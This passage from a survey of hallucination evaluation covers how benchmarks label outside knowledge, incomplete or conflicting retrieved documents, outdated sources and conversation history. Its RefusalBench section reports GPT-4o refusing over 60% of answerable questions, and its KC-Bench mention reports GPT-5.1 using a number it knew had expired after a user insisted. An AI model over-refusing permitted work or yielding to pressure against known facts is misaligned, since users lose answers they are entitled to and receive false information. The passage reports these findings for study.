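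Some earlier researchers gave such cases their own tag. In *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), two annotators marked errors in 600 summaries by two older models, and tagged content as "world knowledge" if it was missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. One summary mentioned "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City". The annotators tagged "Wayne" as world knowledge and "Manchester City" as an error. The model had given "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 and the start of "Manchester City" only 0.10, so a model's confidence may help separate true additions from invented ones.

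Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a stricter rule in *RAGTruth*. They counted details missing from the supplied text as hallucinations, even if the details might be true, because models often get such details wrong and the models' knowledge goes out of date. Their annotators labelled these details "implicit_true" so that other researchers could apply a more lenient rule. The label covers 13.5% of the 14,289 hallucinated stretches of text in the collection. The share is about 29% in question answering and 8% in summarisation, so the choice of rule matters more for question answering.

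### Benign and Questionable hallucinations

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave these cases separate labels in *FaithBench*. They took ten models' summaries of the same passages and kept the passages on which automatic detectors disagreed most. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 660 summaries. A clear hallucination was "Benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supported it and a reader would find it acceptable or welcome. Otherwise it was "Unwanted". Annotators labelled text "Questionable" if its classification "may differ depending on whom you ask".

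Both labels are hard to apply. "Benign" includes statements that logical reasoning supports, but a statement that follows logically from the passage should not count as a hallucination. The annotator also has to guess whether a reader would welcome the addition. "Questionable" is odder because it describes disagreement among annotators, which each annotator has to predict while working alone.

Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.748 for the consistent and Unwanted classes, but fell to 0.58 when they merged Benign with consistent and kept Questionable as a third class. They calculated both figures after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. In the first round, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. The researchers concede that the field needs a better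 taxonomy.

The annotators' own knowledge also affected the data. In a pilot run, many of the sports passages used European terms that the annotators did not know, so the team removed the passages that caused trouble. That was sensible, but it also removed some of the cases in which outside knowledge decides the label. The Nicklaus article stayed in, as did a passage about the Booker Prize that gives the year only as the prize's 46th. One summary of that passage dates the shortlist to 2014, and all the annotators labeled the sentence consistent, though Ding and colleagues point out that it looks Benign by the benchmark's own definitions.

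How models rank depends on how the middle labels are treated. If only Unwanted hallucinations count, 49.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain one, which puts it fourth of the ten models. If all three labels count, its rate is 83.6% and it drops to joint seventh, because in about a fifth of its summaries the worst fault was a Benign hallucination. GPT-4o's rate rises from 39.3% to 65.6%. The passages are deliberately hard and each model has only about 60 summaries, so these rates would not apply to ordinary use.

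Later users of the data have not agreed on how to treat the Benign and Questionable labels either. When the original paper scored detectors, it grouped Benign with consistent and Questionable with Unwanted. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, left out both middle labels as too ambiguous. They also had a model judge sort summaries into consistent, Benign and Unwanted, giving it the human annotations for other summaries of the same article. Of 84 Benign summaries, the judge labelled 10 as Benign, 51 as consistent and 23 as Unwanted.

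### A decision tree for outside knowledge

Ding and colleagues built their benchmark, VeriGray, to replace these judgments about readers with questions about logical implication. Let D be the document, E outside knowledge, and s a sentence of the summary. "D ⊨ s" means that D implies s, "D ⊭ s" means that D does not imply s, and "¬s" means that s is false.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
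| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in s | Officials opened the black box of a jet in Moscow on Friday, as the article reports |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks such an equivalent for some part of s | "Not the first time" that a city received a championship without bidding, where the article describes an earlier case |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | A summary gives the fighter Conor McGregor an eighth title defence that was José Aldo's |
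| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | Six green jackets become six Masters wins |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | A golfer ties a record with two holes-in-one, where the record was for five by all players in a day |

E ∪ D is the document and the outside knowledge combined. Annotators use a decision tree to label each sentence. They first ask whether the sentence states any fact. If it doesn't, as with an offer to tell the reader more, they label it No-Fact. If it does, they check whether the document implies it, and if so, whether explicitly. If the document doesn't imply it, they check whether the document implies the opposite and whether outside knowledge supplies the missing support.

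The label Ambiguous applies when the sentence or the document has several readings and the tree gives them different labels. One summary mentions a chemical plant that moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article explicitly supports this sentence if 2007 is the date of the protests, but the sentence is Fabricated if 2007 is the date of the move. The ambiguity is grammatical, so knowing more about the plant would not resolve it. The annotators record both labels.

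If the election summary had given the year as 2015, the sentence would be labeled Fabricated, because the article does not give the year and outside knowledge does not support 2015. An invented detail that nobody could check would get the same label.

The boundary of E is less clear than the notation implies. Ding and colleagues exclude knowledge of language from E and treat it as part of every document, since nobody could read the document without it. But to a golf writer, "to wear a green jacket" is an expression for winning the Masters, and an annotator who read it that way could reasonably label the sentence Implicitly-Supported. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) found a similar case in older data, in which a model treated "Red Devils" as a name for Manchester United and the human annotator apparently did not. They reviewed 1,749 test items from 14 benchmarks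 and judged 159 ambiguous, about a fifth of them because the answer depended on knowledge that the document lacked.

The procedure for recording evidence is the most useful part of the scheme. The annotators searched with Bing, and could label a sentence Out-Dependent only if they cited a reliable page, such as a Wikipedia article or a report from a major news outlet. The team saved these pages and published them with the data, so anyone can see which outside fact supported each label. The annotators for *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) also consulted Wikipedia and the web, but did not systematically log how often.

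A reader can use a saved page to confirm that a sentence is Out-Dependent, but no page can prove that a Fabricated sentence has no support anywhere. If a model adds an obscure true fact and the annotator's search misses it, the annotator will label the sentence Fabricated.

### How far the error rate moves

VeriGray uses documents from FaithBench but not its labels. Ding and colleagues removed documents that were very short or contradicted themselves, and added new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. The dataset has 412 summaries, with 2,044 sentences in total.

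About 74% of the sentences are faithful, 61% explicitly and 13% implicitly. About 15% are unfaithful, and most of these are Fabricated. Another 9% are Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% are Ambiguous. The error rate is therefore about 15%, or about 24% if Out-Dependent sentences count as errors.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest share of unfaithful sentences at 3%, compared with 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 have the highest share of Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences, at 16%. Counting these as errors raises GPT-5's rate from 6% to 22%. Qwen3-8B makes more than five times as many errors as GPT-5 when only unfaithful sentences count, but at most about twice as many when all three categories do. A plausible reason is that models with more knowledge use more of it when summarising.

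The documents come from a collection that Bao and colleagues chose for its difficulty, so the 9% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary news articles. Still, nine percentage points is larger than the gap between some of the models.

The prompt also matters, because it told the summarising models to stick solely to the text in the passage. A summary that adds "2014" to an article that gives no year breaks this instruction, even though the year is right. It is much harder to say that the Nicklaus summary breaks it, because the article's writer meant Masters wins. Both sentences are labelled Out-Dependent. The label identifies sentences whose status depends on the rule about outside knowledge, but it does not distinguish interpreting the article from adding to it, which a rule for users would probably need to do.

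### Detectors and the ranking loss

Ding and colleagues then tested whether automatic detectors could reproduce the human labels. In the simpler test, they left out the Out-Dependent, Ambiguous and No-Fact sentences and asked only whether a detector could tell faithful sentences from unfaithful ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful sentences that the detector accepts and the share of unfaithful sentences that it catches, so guessing scores 50%.

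| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences caught | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved evidence | 83.6% | 72.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 33.4% |
| Lynx 70B, trained for the task | 66.1% | 38.7% | 42.1% |
| MiniCheck 7B, trained for the task | 60.8% | 25.7% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 44.3% |

Retrieval helped GPT-5 surprisingly little, given the favourable conditions. For each sentence, a search program picked three snippets from the web pages that the annotators had saved for the Out-Dependent sentences. The collection therefore already contained the evidence for those sentences, which would not be true in ordinary use.

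When the detectors had to name the exact label, all of them missed most Out-Dependent sentences, usually labeling them faithful. With retrieval, GPT-5 was right more often when it used the label, but it did not find more of these sentences. Ding and colleagues suggest that models draw on their own knowledge without distinguishing it from what the article says. This seems likely, because a model that has learned what a green jacket means has to work out what the article would convey to a reader who hasn't, and retrieving more evidence about golf doesn't help with that.

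The ranking loss uses the middle labels by ordering all six from least to most faithful: Contradicting, Fabricated, Ambiguous, Out-Dependent, Implicitly-Supported, Explicitly-Supported. For every pair of sentences with different labels, it compares the detector's verdicts, which are only "faithful" or "unfaithful". The loss for a pair is 0 if the detector accepts only the more faithful sentence, 0.5 if it gives both the same verdict, and 1 if it accepts only the less faithful one. The ranking loss is the average over these pairs.

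Suppose a summary has four sentences, one each of Fabricated, Out-Dependent, Implicitly-Supported and Explicitly-Supported, which form six pairs. A tie counts as half an error. A detector that rejects only the Fabricated sentence gets three pairs right and ties on the other three, for a loss of 1.5/6, or 25%. If it also rejects the Out-Dependent sentence, only two pairs are tied and the loss is 1/6, or about 17%. A detector that rejects only the Out-Dependent sentence orders one pair wrongly and ties on three, for a loss of 2.5/6, or about 42%. A detector that accepts all four sentences ties on every pair, for a loss of 50%.

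A loss of zero is impossible here, because two verdicts cannot rank six labels. By a rough estimate from the published shares of each label, a detector that rejected exactly the unfaithful, Ambiguous and Out-Dependent sentences would have a loss of about 18%, and one that rejected exactly the unfaithful sentences would have about 28%. GPT-5's 32% is therefore less bad than it looks. Oddly, because so many sentences are Explicitly-Supported, a detector would get the lowest loss, about 9%, by rejecting everything else, including the Implicitly-Supported sentences that the document implies.

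Fewer errors get through if a detector accepts only the sentences it rates as well supported and passes the rest to a person. GPT-5 with retrieval could accept over 60% of the sentences this way, with an error rate below 4% among those accepted.

### Two annotators and a consistent world

The labels depend heavily on two graduate students who work on language processing. Their knowledge probably overlaps more than that of two random readers, which matters when they are deciding what counts as outside knowledge. The second annotator reviewed every label, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed, so we can't tell whether the formal definitions are easier to apply than Benign and Questionable were. Ding and colleagues also used five model judges to look for mistakes, but only in sentences that were neither Out-Dependent nor Ambiguous, so these two new labels were checked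 less than the familiar ones.

VeriGray covers only summarisation. Judging by the figures from Niu and colleagues, true but unsourced details make up a larger share of hallucinations in question answering, where users may also be happier to receive them.

The definitions also assume that the document and the world never contradict each other. For the text that dates Google's founding to 2001, a summary that gives the year as 1998 is Contradicting, because the text implies that it is false. It is also Out-Dependent, because outside knowledge implies it and the text does not. Moreover, contradictory statements together imply every statement, so once the text conflicts with outside knowledge, any sentence that the text did not imply would count as Out-Dependent, and nothing could be Fabricated. An evaluator could avoid the overlap by checking for contradiction first, but would still need a conflict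 policy for documents that are wrong or out of date.

### Whether the addition is welcome

Researchers in 2026 have given more attention to what the task allows. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models on five datasets. When claims were checked against the source alone, the human summaries scored higher on four datasets. On the fifth, SciNews, where people explain research papers to a general audience, the human summaries scored 0.689 and the models averaged about 0.741. The human score recovered when web evidence also counted. The researchers conclude that the strict check had penalised useful background, much as it had with Maynez and colleagues' BBC journalists. The SciNews prompt invited explanations of technical terms, while the prompts for the other four datasets forbade new information.

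*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) makes the case against leniency, treating any answer without support in the system's own documents as a "grounding violation", even if it is correct. Tests often use well-known public facts, which models tend to remember correctly, so a model can ignore its documents and still score well on accuracy. Ignoring them leads to confident inventions when the question is about something the model never learned, such as a company's internal rules. This is a good reason to count Out-Dependent answers separately, even where users welcome them.

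*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) takes a similar approach to geography. Models received a short set of data about a neighbourhood and could fill gaps in the data with general knowledge that didn't contradict it. A claim from outside the data counts as "recall" if it is correct or reasonably defensible, and as hallucination otherwise. For example, naming the Marais district is recall when the data contain only figures for that part of Paris. Recall is clearly acceptable here because the instructions permit outside knowledge, whereas it is unsettled whether Out-Dependent sentences are acceptable.

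Inferences from the data were still hard to distinguish from recalled knowledge. Perez compared a human annotator's labels with a model judge's on 2,203 claims, and they disagreed on 330. In the largest group of disagreements, 88 claims, the human labeled statements such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce" as fair inferences from the data, while the judge labeled them as recall. When the comparison only separated acceptable claims from errors, agreement rose from 85.0% to 91.6%. The distinction between inference and recall therefore matters less in a task that allows both.

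Some evaluators avoid a middle category by stating in the judge's prompt how to treat outside knowledge, and their rules can be opposites. *WinSyn* (2026), a benchmark for questions about company documents, requires the judge to mark common knowledge as supported. *AgenticSum* (2026), which deals with clinical summaries, requires the judge to reject anything that depends on inference or prior medical knowledge, which would exclude even some Implicitly-Supported sentences. The clinical rule is harsh, but it can catch wrong inferences. If a patient's notes list the drug metformin without a diagnosis, a summary that mentions diabetes will usually be right, but doctors also prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome.

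## Retrieved documents that are incomplete, outdated or contradictory

Suppose someone asks a web-searching chatbot when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. One search result gives April 4, 2017, and another gives May 30, 2017, the date of the last episode. The chatbot replies that the season premiered on April 4 and came out on May 30, and cites a search result for each date. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses a response like this as an example of what a model should not do, even though the retrieved text supports both statements.

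A faithfulness test treats the supplied text as correct, which is reasonable for a summary because the user chose the document. In RAG, a search program chooses the documents, and they may lack the answer, contradict each other, or contradict something the model correctly learned in training. The label "supported by the retrieved text" does not show any of these faults.

### What RAGTruth records

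RAGTruth (Niu et al., 2024) is a strict and detailed test of faithfulness. In each of its almost 18,000 responses, one of six models from 2023 answered a question using three passages, described a business using data records, or summarised news. Annotators sorted each hallucinated stretch of text into one of four types.

| Type | Source | Model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | A restaurant's record has "false" under reservations | The restaurant takes reservations |
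| Subtle conflict | A reviewer complains that the restaurant is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout | The restaurant offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A recipe adds onions to mashed potatoes | The recipe adds cooked onions |

The line between evident and subtle is not always clear. Another example of subtle baseless information is a claim that a happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm, when the source only praises the happy hour. Those times look as plainly invented as the delivery service. Two annotators agreed on whether a response contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact stretches of text in 78.8%.

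RAGTruth has one mark for details that may be true but are absent from the source, and another, "due_to_null", for claims based on missing data. Some business records contain "null", an empty value, under a heading such as Wi-Fi, and models often treated this as a "no". Niu and colleagues counted the resulting statements as baseless because an empty field leaves the matter open. The instructions to the models did not explain this rule.

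The rule greatly increases GPT-4's error count. In the business descriptions, 209 of its 354 hallucinated spans carry the mark, compared with 69 of GPT-3.5's 384. The two models have similar totals under the rule, but if "null" could mean "no", GPT-4 would have fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5. Across all tasks, 14% of GPT-4's responses and 66% of Mistral-7B's contained a hallucination, though these rates are now only of historical interest.

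Researchers still use the collection. In a 2026 study, for example, Agnimo and colleagues gave each response a single yes-or-no label, so a true but unsourced detail counted the same as an invented one. Even the full set of labels describes only the response and has no label for passages that are out of date or contradict each other.

### When the documents do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks which country Ali lives in, when the retrieved text says only that he lives in Paris, which could be the one in France or the one in Texas. If a model answers "France" and is right by luck, the answer fails a faithfulness test because the text doesn't support it, but passes a factuality test. If Ali lives in Texas, the answer fails both tests. If the model abstains, neither test finds a false claim.

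An evaluator who also records whether the text was sufficient to answer the question can tell good abstentions from bad ones. Abstaining is right in Ali's case, but it would be wrong if the text added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille that weekend, because that almost rules out Texas.

Joren and colleagues call a supplied text sufficient for a question if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place if the question is about a birthplace. It doesn't have to be true, so a text that wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 is sufficient for the question of when Google was founded. This makes the definition usable while a system is running, when nobody has the correct answer to compare with.

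The definition also limits how far a reader may guess. Text saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. Inconclusive or contradictory text can also be insufficient, unless it helps the reader choose between the possible answers.

To see whether a model could rate sufficiency, the researchers labelled 115 difficult cases by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93.0% of their labels. Checking whether the words of the correct answer appeared in the text matched 80.9%. The researchers then compared how five models from 2024 answered the same questions.

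| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text | Right, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

With insufficient text, the models gave a wrong answer 15% to 40% of the time. Only about 52 questions had insufficient text, so the differences between models are uncertain. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error rate was 3.2% with sufficient text and 36.5% with insufficient text, a large enough difference to suggest that most of its errors came from gaps in the documents. Gemma's errors with sufficient text suggest that it had trouble reading the documents.

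Right answers are also hard to interpret when the text is insufficient. On larger sets of questions, the leading models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Joren and colleagues think that most of these right answers came from knowledge learned in training, but some of the questions had only two possible answers, so a model could also have guessed correctly. A factuality test gives full credit whether the model knew the answer or guessed it.

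More recent work suggests that abstaining is harder when the documents look relevant. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers removed the passage that supported the answer, along with others on its topic, and replaced them with ten other passages. Models correctly refused 95.0% of the time when the replacements were random, but only 74% to 77% of the time when the replacements came from three of the search methods tested. A benchmark that tests abstention with random passages would therefore make models look safer than they are in normal use, where a search program tries to find relevant passages.

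In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested over 30 models on six kinds of defect, including missing information, contradictions and ambiguity. They started from questions that leading models could answer and used language models, including some of those tested, to introduce the defects. A refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the right defect. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

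In the single-document test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. An evaluation that counted only false claims would miss these unnecessary refusals and rate the model as excellent.

### When the documents contradict each other

In the *Prison Break* case, both dates pass a faithfulness test that accepts support from any one document, but the May date fails a factuality test. Neither test records that the documents disagreed or that the chatbot overlooked the disagreement.

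Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the documents differ. They collected 458 queries, retrieved about nine search results for each, and had two annotators with linguistic expertise label how the results related to each other. A third annotator reviewed the labels.

| Relation between the results | Example question | Expected response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer, without added doubt | 161 |
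| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the debate neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the most recent figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the unreliable source | 5 |

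Cattan and colleagues chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so the counts are a poor guide to ordinary searches. With a standard prompt, the search results supported 90.5% to 98.5% of the factual sentences in the models' responses, but only 59.4% to 68.3% of the responses had the expected form. When the researchers told the models which relation applied, that share rose to between 87.6% and 90.6%, so the models could usually write the right kind of response when given the relation. On their own, they identified the relation correctly only 53.1% to 65.3% of the time.

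Models had the most difficulty when the retrieved documents expressed conflicting opinions. They tended to present only one side or favour it heavily. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using extended thinking, gave the expected response in 36.2% of these cases. Asking it to identify how the documents were related before answering raised this to 73.3%, but lowered its score on questions without a conflict from 78.4% to 74.7%.

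These expectations are the researchers' judgment of how a person would respond, and other researchers have chosen differently. If one document puts a company's revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million, Muhamed and colleagues require the model to refuse to answer. Under Cattan and colleagues' scheme, the model should determine whether one figure is outdated or wrong and answer with the other, so a refusal could pass the first benchmark and fail the second.

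Two papers from October 2026 show how an evaluator might record the conflict itself. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* reuses Cattan and colleagues' prompt to classify how the sources relate. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* has a judge decide whether the sources differ on a core fact, ignoring differences of wording or detail, and whether the agent acknowledged the difference. An agent that blends conflicting sources into one conclusion gets the label "conflict_missed", which would presumably also apply to the *Prison Break* answer.

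Such a label is needed because a policy that works for one document can fail when two conflict. In their Freedonia example, Liu and colleagues let retrieved documents override the model's memory and assume that they are factually correct. Two contradictory documents can't both be correct, so an evaluator would have to drop the assumption and rank them.

### When the documents contradict what the model learned

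A retrieved document may also be outdated when the model has learned the current answer in training. If the model repeats the document, its answer passes a faithfulness test but fails a factuality test. If it gives the answer it learned, the results are reversed.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often outdated documents mislead models in this way. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. An answer counts as "poisoned" if the model answers correctly without a document but incorrectly when given an outdated one. This definition separates errors caused by the document from errors the model would have made anyway.

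The outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the prompt presented it without comment. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge if the two conflicted, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Each of these comparisons used only about 50 questions. This also happens with strong models. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

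The instruction to follow the document is a conflict policy, so a model that obeys it and gives an outdated answer has done what the developer asked. The fault then seems to lie mainly with the developer or the search program. The rates of 30% and 37% are more worrying as evidence about the models, because nobody had told them to prefer the document. Ignoring documents would not be a good remedy, because models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, and getting them to do so is the reason for using RAG.

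Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. For 50 of the cases, they kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The dates alone had little effect. When the text also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Large models can evidently use a stated end date but rarely infer one from a publication date. An evaluator therefore needs to record when the document was written and whether it still applied when the user asked.

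An outdated document can be worse than no document. In *HoH* (2025), models that received only outdated passages often gave harmful wrong answers with confidence. With neither kind of passage, models were right less often than with current ones, but they expressed more uncertainty and did less harm than with outdated ones.

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when it suspects that a document is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a test that replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixes the passage with four others that do not contain the answer. The model is supposed to abstain, but the text is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition because it contains a plausible answer. RAGTruth's annotators would accept the wrong answer as faithful, while the right answer, given from memory, would count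 as correct on a factuality test. Readers can interpret any of these labels only if they know what the model answers without the document.

### Which source people expect to win

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 299 American chatbot users how a chatbot should respond when a source contradicts its first answer. About 84% agreed that it should keep a correct answer, and 93% that it should adjust more when a source brings it closer to the truth. In a second round with 144 people, after the researchers had corrected an example, 96% agreed that a chatbot should adjust more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one.

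Keeping correct answers and moving toward the truth are hard to object to, but neither principle can serve as a policy for resolving conflicts, because a chatbot that could identify the correct answer would have no conflict to resolve. Ranking sources by reliability is more practical. The survey doesn't cover some common cases, such as a conflict between an old but reliable source and a new one, or a document that the user wants the chatbot to follow even if it is wrong.

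The 13 models tested did not apply the principle that more reliable sources deserve more weight. After each model answered a question with a number, researchers told it that a named news site had given a particular figure. The models adjusted their answers more for the more reliable of two sites only 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a source contradicted them, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was no better than the others at weighing reliability. Asking models to rate each source before answering helped only a little.

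A model's stated preferences among sources do not reliably predict its choices. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares the choices that 13 models made between conflicting data tables with the preferences they stated when asked directly. The tables came from sources such as a civil registry or social media users. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the model's choice.

Developers' expectations are visible mainly in their prompts. Niu and colleagues report that prompts in RAG applications usually instruct models not to state facts that the documents do not support. In practice, this gives every document priority over the model's training, but it does not establish which document takes priority when they conflict. Users may also push for a source that the model should reject. In *KC-Bench* (2026), a database gave two contact numbers, one of them marked "Not in Use".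 Some models, including GPT-5.1, recognized that this number had expired but used it anyway after a simulated user insisted.

### One answer under three policies

Ahmed and colleagues mention changes in medical advice, including one about beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. Doctors used to give them routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. In an invented but realistic example, a doctor asks a hospital's chatbot whether such a patient should routinely get a beta blocker. The chatbot retrieves a 2023 guideline with the old advice and a 2026 revision that withdraws it for these patients, and it answers "Yes".

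| Conflict policy | Status of the claim | Label | What else to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest version wins | False | Hallucination | The model had the revision but followed the old guideline |
| The version that the hospital has adopted wins, and it still uses the 2023 one | True | No hallucination | A newer version exists |
| Neither version wins, and the chatbot must report the disagreement | Unknown | No hallucination | The model missed the conflict |

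Whichever of the three policies the hospital chose, the answer would pass an ordinary faithfulness test, because the 2023 guideline supports it, and fail a factuality test against current medical advice. So neither test could show whether the chatbot had followed that policy.

When a guideline has been revised, the latest version should probably take precedence by default, because a revision is meant to replace the earlier text. Preferring the latest document would be a poor rule in general. A news article from 2026 should not override a guideline from 2023, and two medical societies can publish different advice in the same year. The hospital's own rule may also be defensible for a few weeks while staff prepare for the change, but it becomes harder to defend if the revision warns of harm.

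The policy must also be one the model can apply. If the search program strips the dates from both documents, the answer is still false under the latest-version policy, but the model could not have determined which version was later. The hospital would then need to fix the search program. If the dates are there and the revision is marked as replacing the 2023 text, the error is much more clearly the model's.

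The chatbot could also have answered that the 2023 guideline recommends a beta blocker for this patient and that the 2026 revision does not. Both claims are true under every policy in the table, because each is only about what a document contains. The doctor would still have to find out which version the hospital uses.

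## Conversation history and an agent's surroundings

In a conversation, the model's own earlier answers become part of the supplied text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Google began, and it answers 2001 instead of 1998. The user then asks how old the company was when it first sold shares to the public in 2004, and the chatbot answers three. Asked when Google turns 25, it answers 2026. Someone who fact-checks the answers one at a time will find three errors, but in the context of the whole conversation, the last two answers are correct calculations based on one wrong date.

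The wrong date could also have come from the user. The later answers would be just as false, but the chatbot's fault would be failing to correct a false statement rather than inventing one. If the user had asked it to assume the date for a puzzle, the chatbot would not be at fault.

| Who said 2001 | Later answer | Against the real world | Against the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | Google turns 25 in 2026 | False | Consistent |
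| The user | Google turns 25 in 2026 | False | Consistent |
| The chatbot | Google turned 25 in 2023 | True | Contradicts the chatbot's earlier answer |
| The user | Google turned 25 in 2023 | True | Contradicts the user |

The first two rows get the same labels, so an evaluator has to record separately where the date came from. The third row is awkward for any scheme with a category for self-contradiction, because the contradiction only appears when the chatbot gives its second answer. That answer is likely to get the label even though it is the true one. In the fourth row, the chatbot is right to depart from what the user said, but it should point out that it is doing so.

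### Contradictions in real conversations

Contradictions with earlier turns seem to be rare, at least in short conversations. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) labelled 400 English conversations that real users had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Each conversation in the collection, called AuthenHallu, has two exchanges, each made up of one user message and the model's response. The researchers left out story writing and programming because such output is hard to judge objectively. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 exchanges (31.4%) and sorted them by what the response conflicted with.

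| Category | Exchanges | Share of hallucinated exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-conflicting | 157 | 62.5% |
| Input-conflicting | 85 | 33.9% |
| Context-conflicting | 9 | 3.6% |

Nine is probably too low for conversations in general, because a conversation of two exchanges has only one earlier answer to contradict. Some of the nine may not involve an earlier answer. In the example that Ren and colleagues give, a model contradicts itself within a single response while solving a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball.

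The input-conflicting category is broad. In its example, a user asks how to make amphetamine and the model describes the drug instead. The response doesn't answer the question, but it may not contain a false claim, in which case it would not be a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' unified definition. A third of the cases are in this category, so the 31.4% figure could be considerably lower under that definition.

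The published counts also show that errors cluster. At least one exchange was hallucinated in 163 conversations, which means that both were in 88 of them. If the two exchanges went wrong independently, both would be hallucinated in at most about 39 conversations. The first error may have caused the second, but a weak model or a hard topic would produce the same pattern. The hallucination rate was 60% both for questions about mathematics and for questions about dates, and a user who asks one such question may well follow it with another.

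A judge that sees only the second exchange cannot detect that it contradicts the first. Ren and colleagues therefore tested whether showing the preceding exchange helps. They asked six openly available models to categorize the hallucinated responses, and scored them by F1 averaged over the categories, with more weight for the common ones.

| Model | Exchange alone | With the preceding exchange |
|---|---|---|
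| Gemma-3-27B | 69.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0 | 52.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 40.9 | 42.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.0 | 20.3 |

Three models improved slightly and three got worse, including the best one. Only the labels of second exchanges could change, because the first exchange of a conversation has nothing before it, so the effect on second exchanges was larger than the table suggests. On the simpler task of deciding whether a response was hallucinated, five of the six models did worse with the extra exchange. Llama-3.1-8B caught 61% of the hallucinations instead of 49%, but the share of the responses it flagged that were actually hallucinated fell from 54% to 39%. It may have been flagging second responses because of errors in the first.

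These are fairly small models, and a strong judge from 2026 may use the history better. The human labels are uncertain too. Three annotators independently labeled half of the conversations and agreed moderately on whether a response was hallucinated, with a kappa of 0.591, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Even so, anyone who adds the history to a judge's prompt should check that the labels improve.

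### HalluHard and its two tests of a citation

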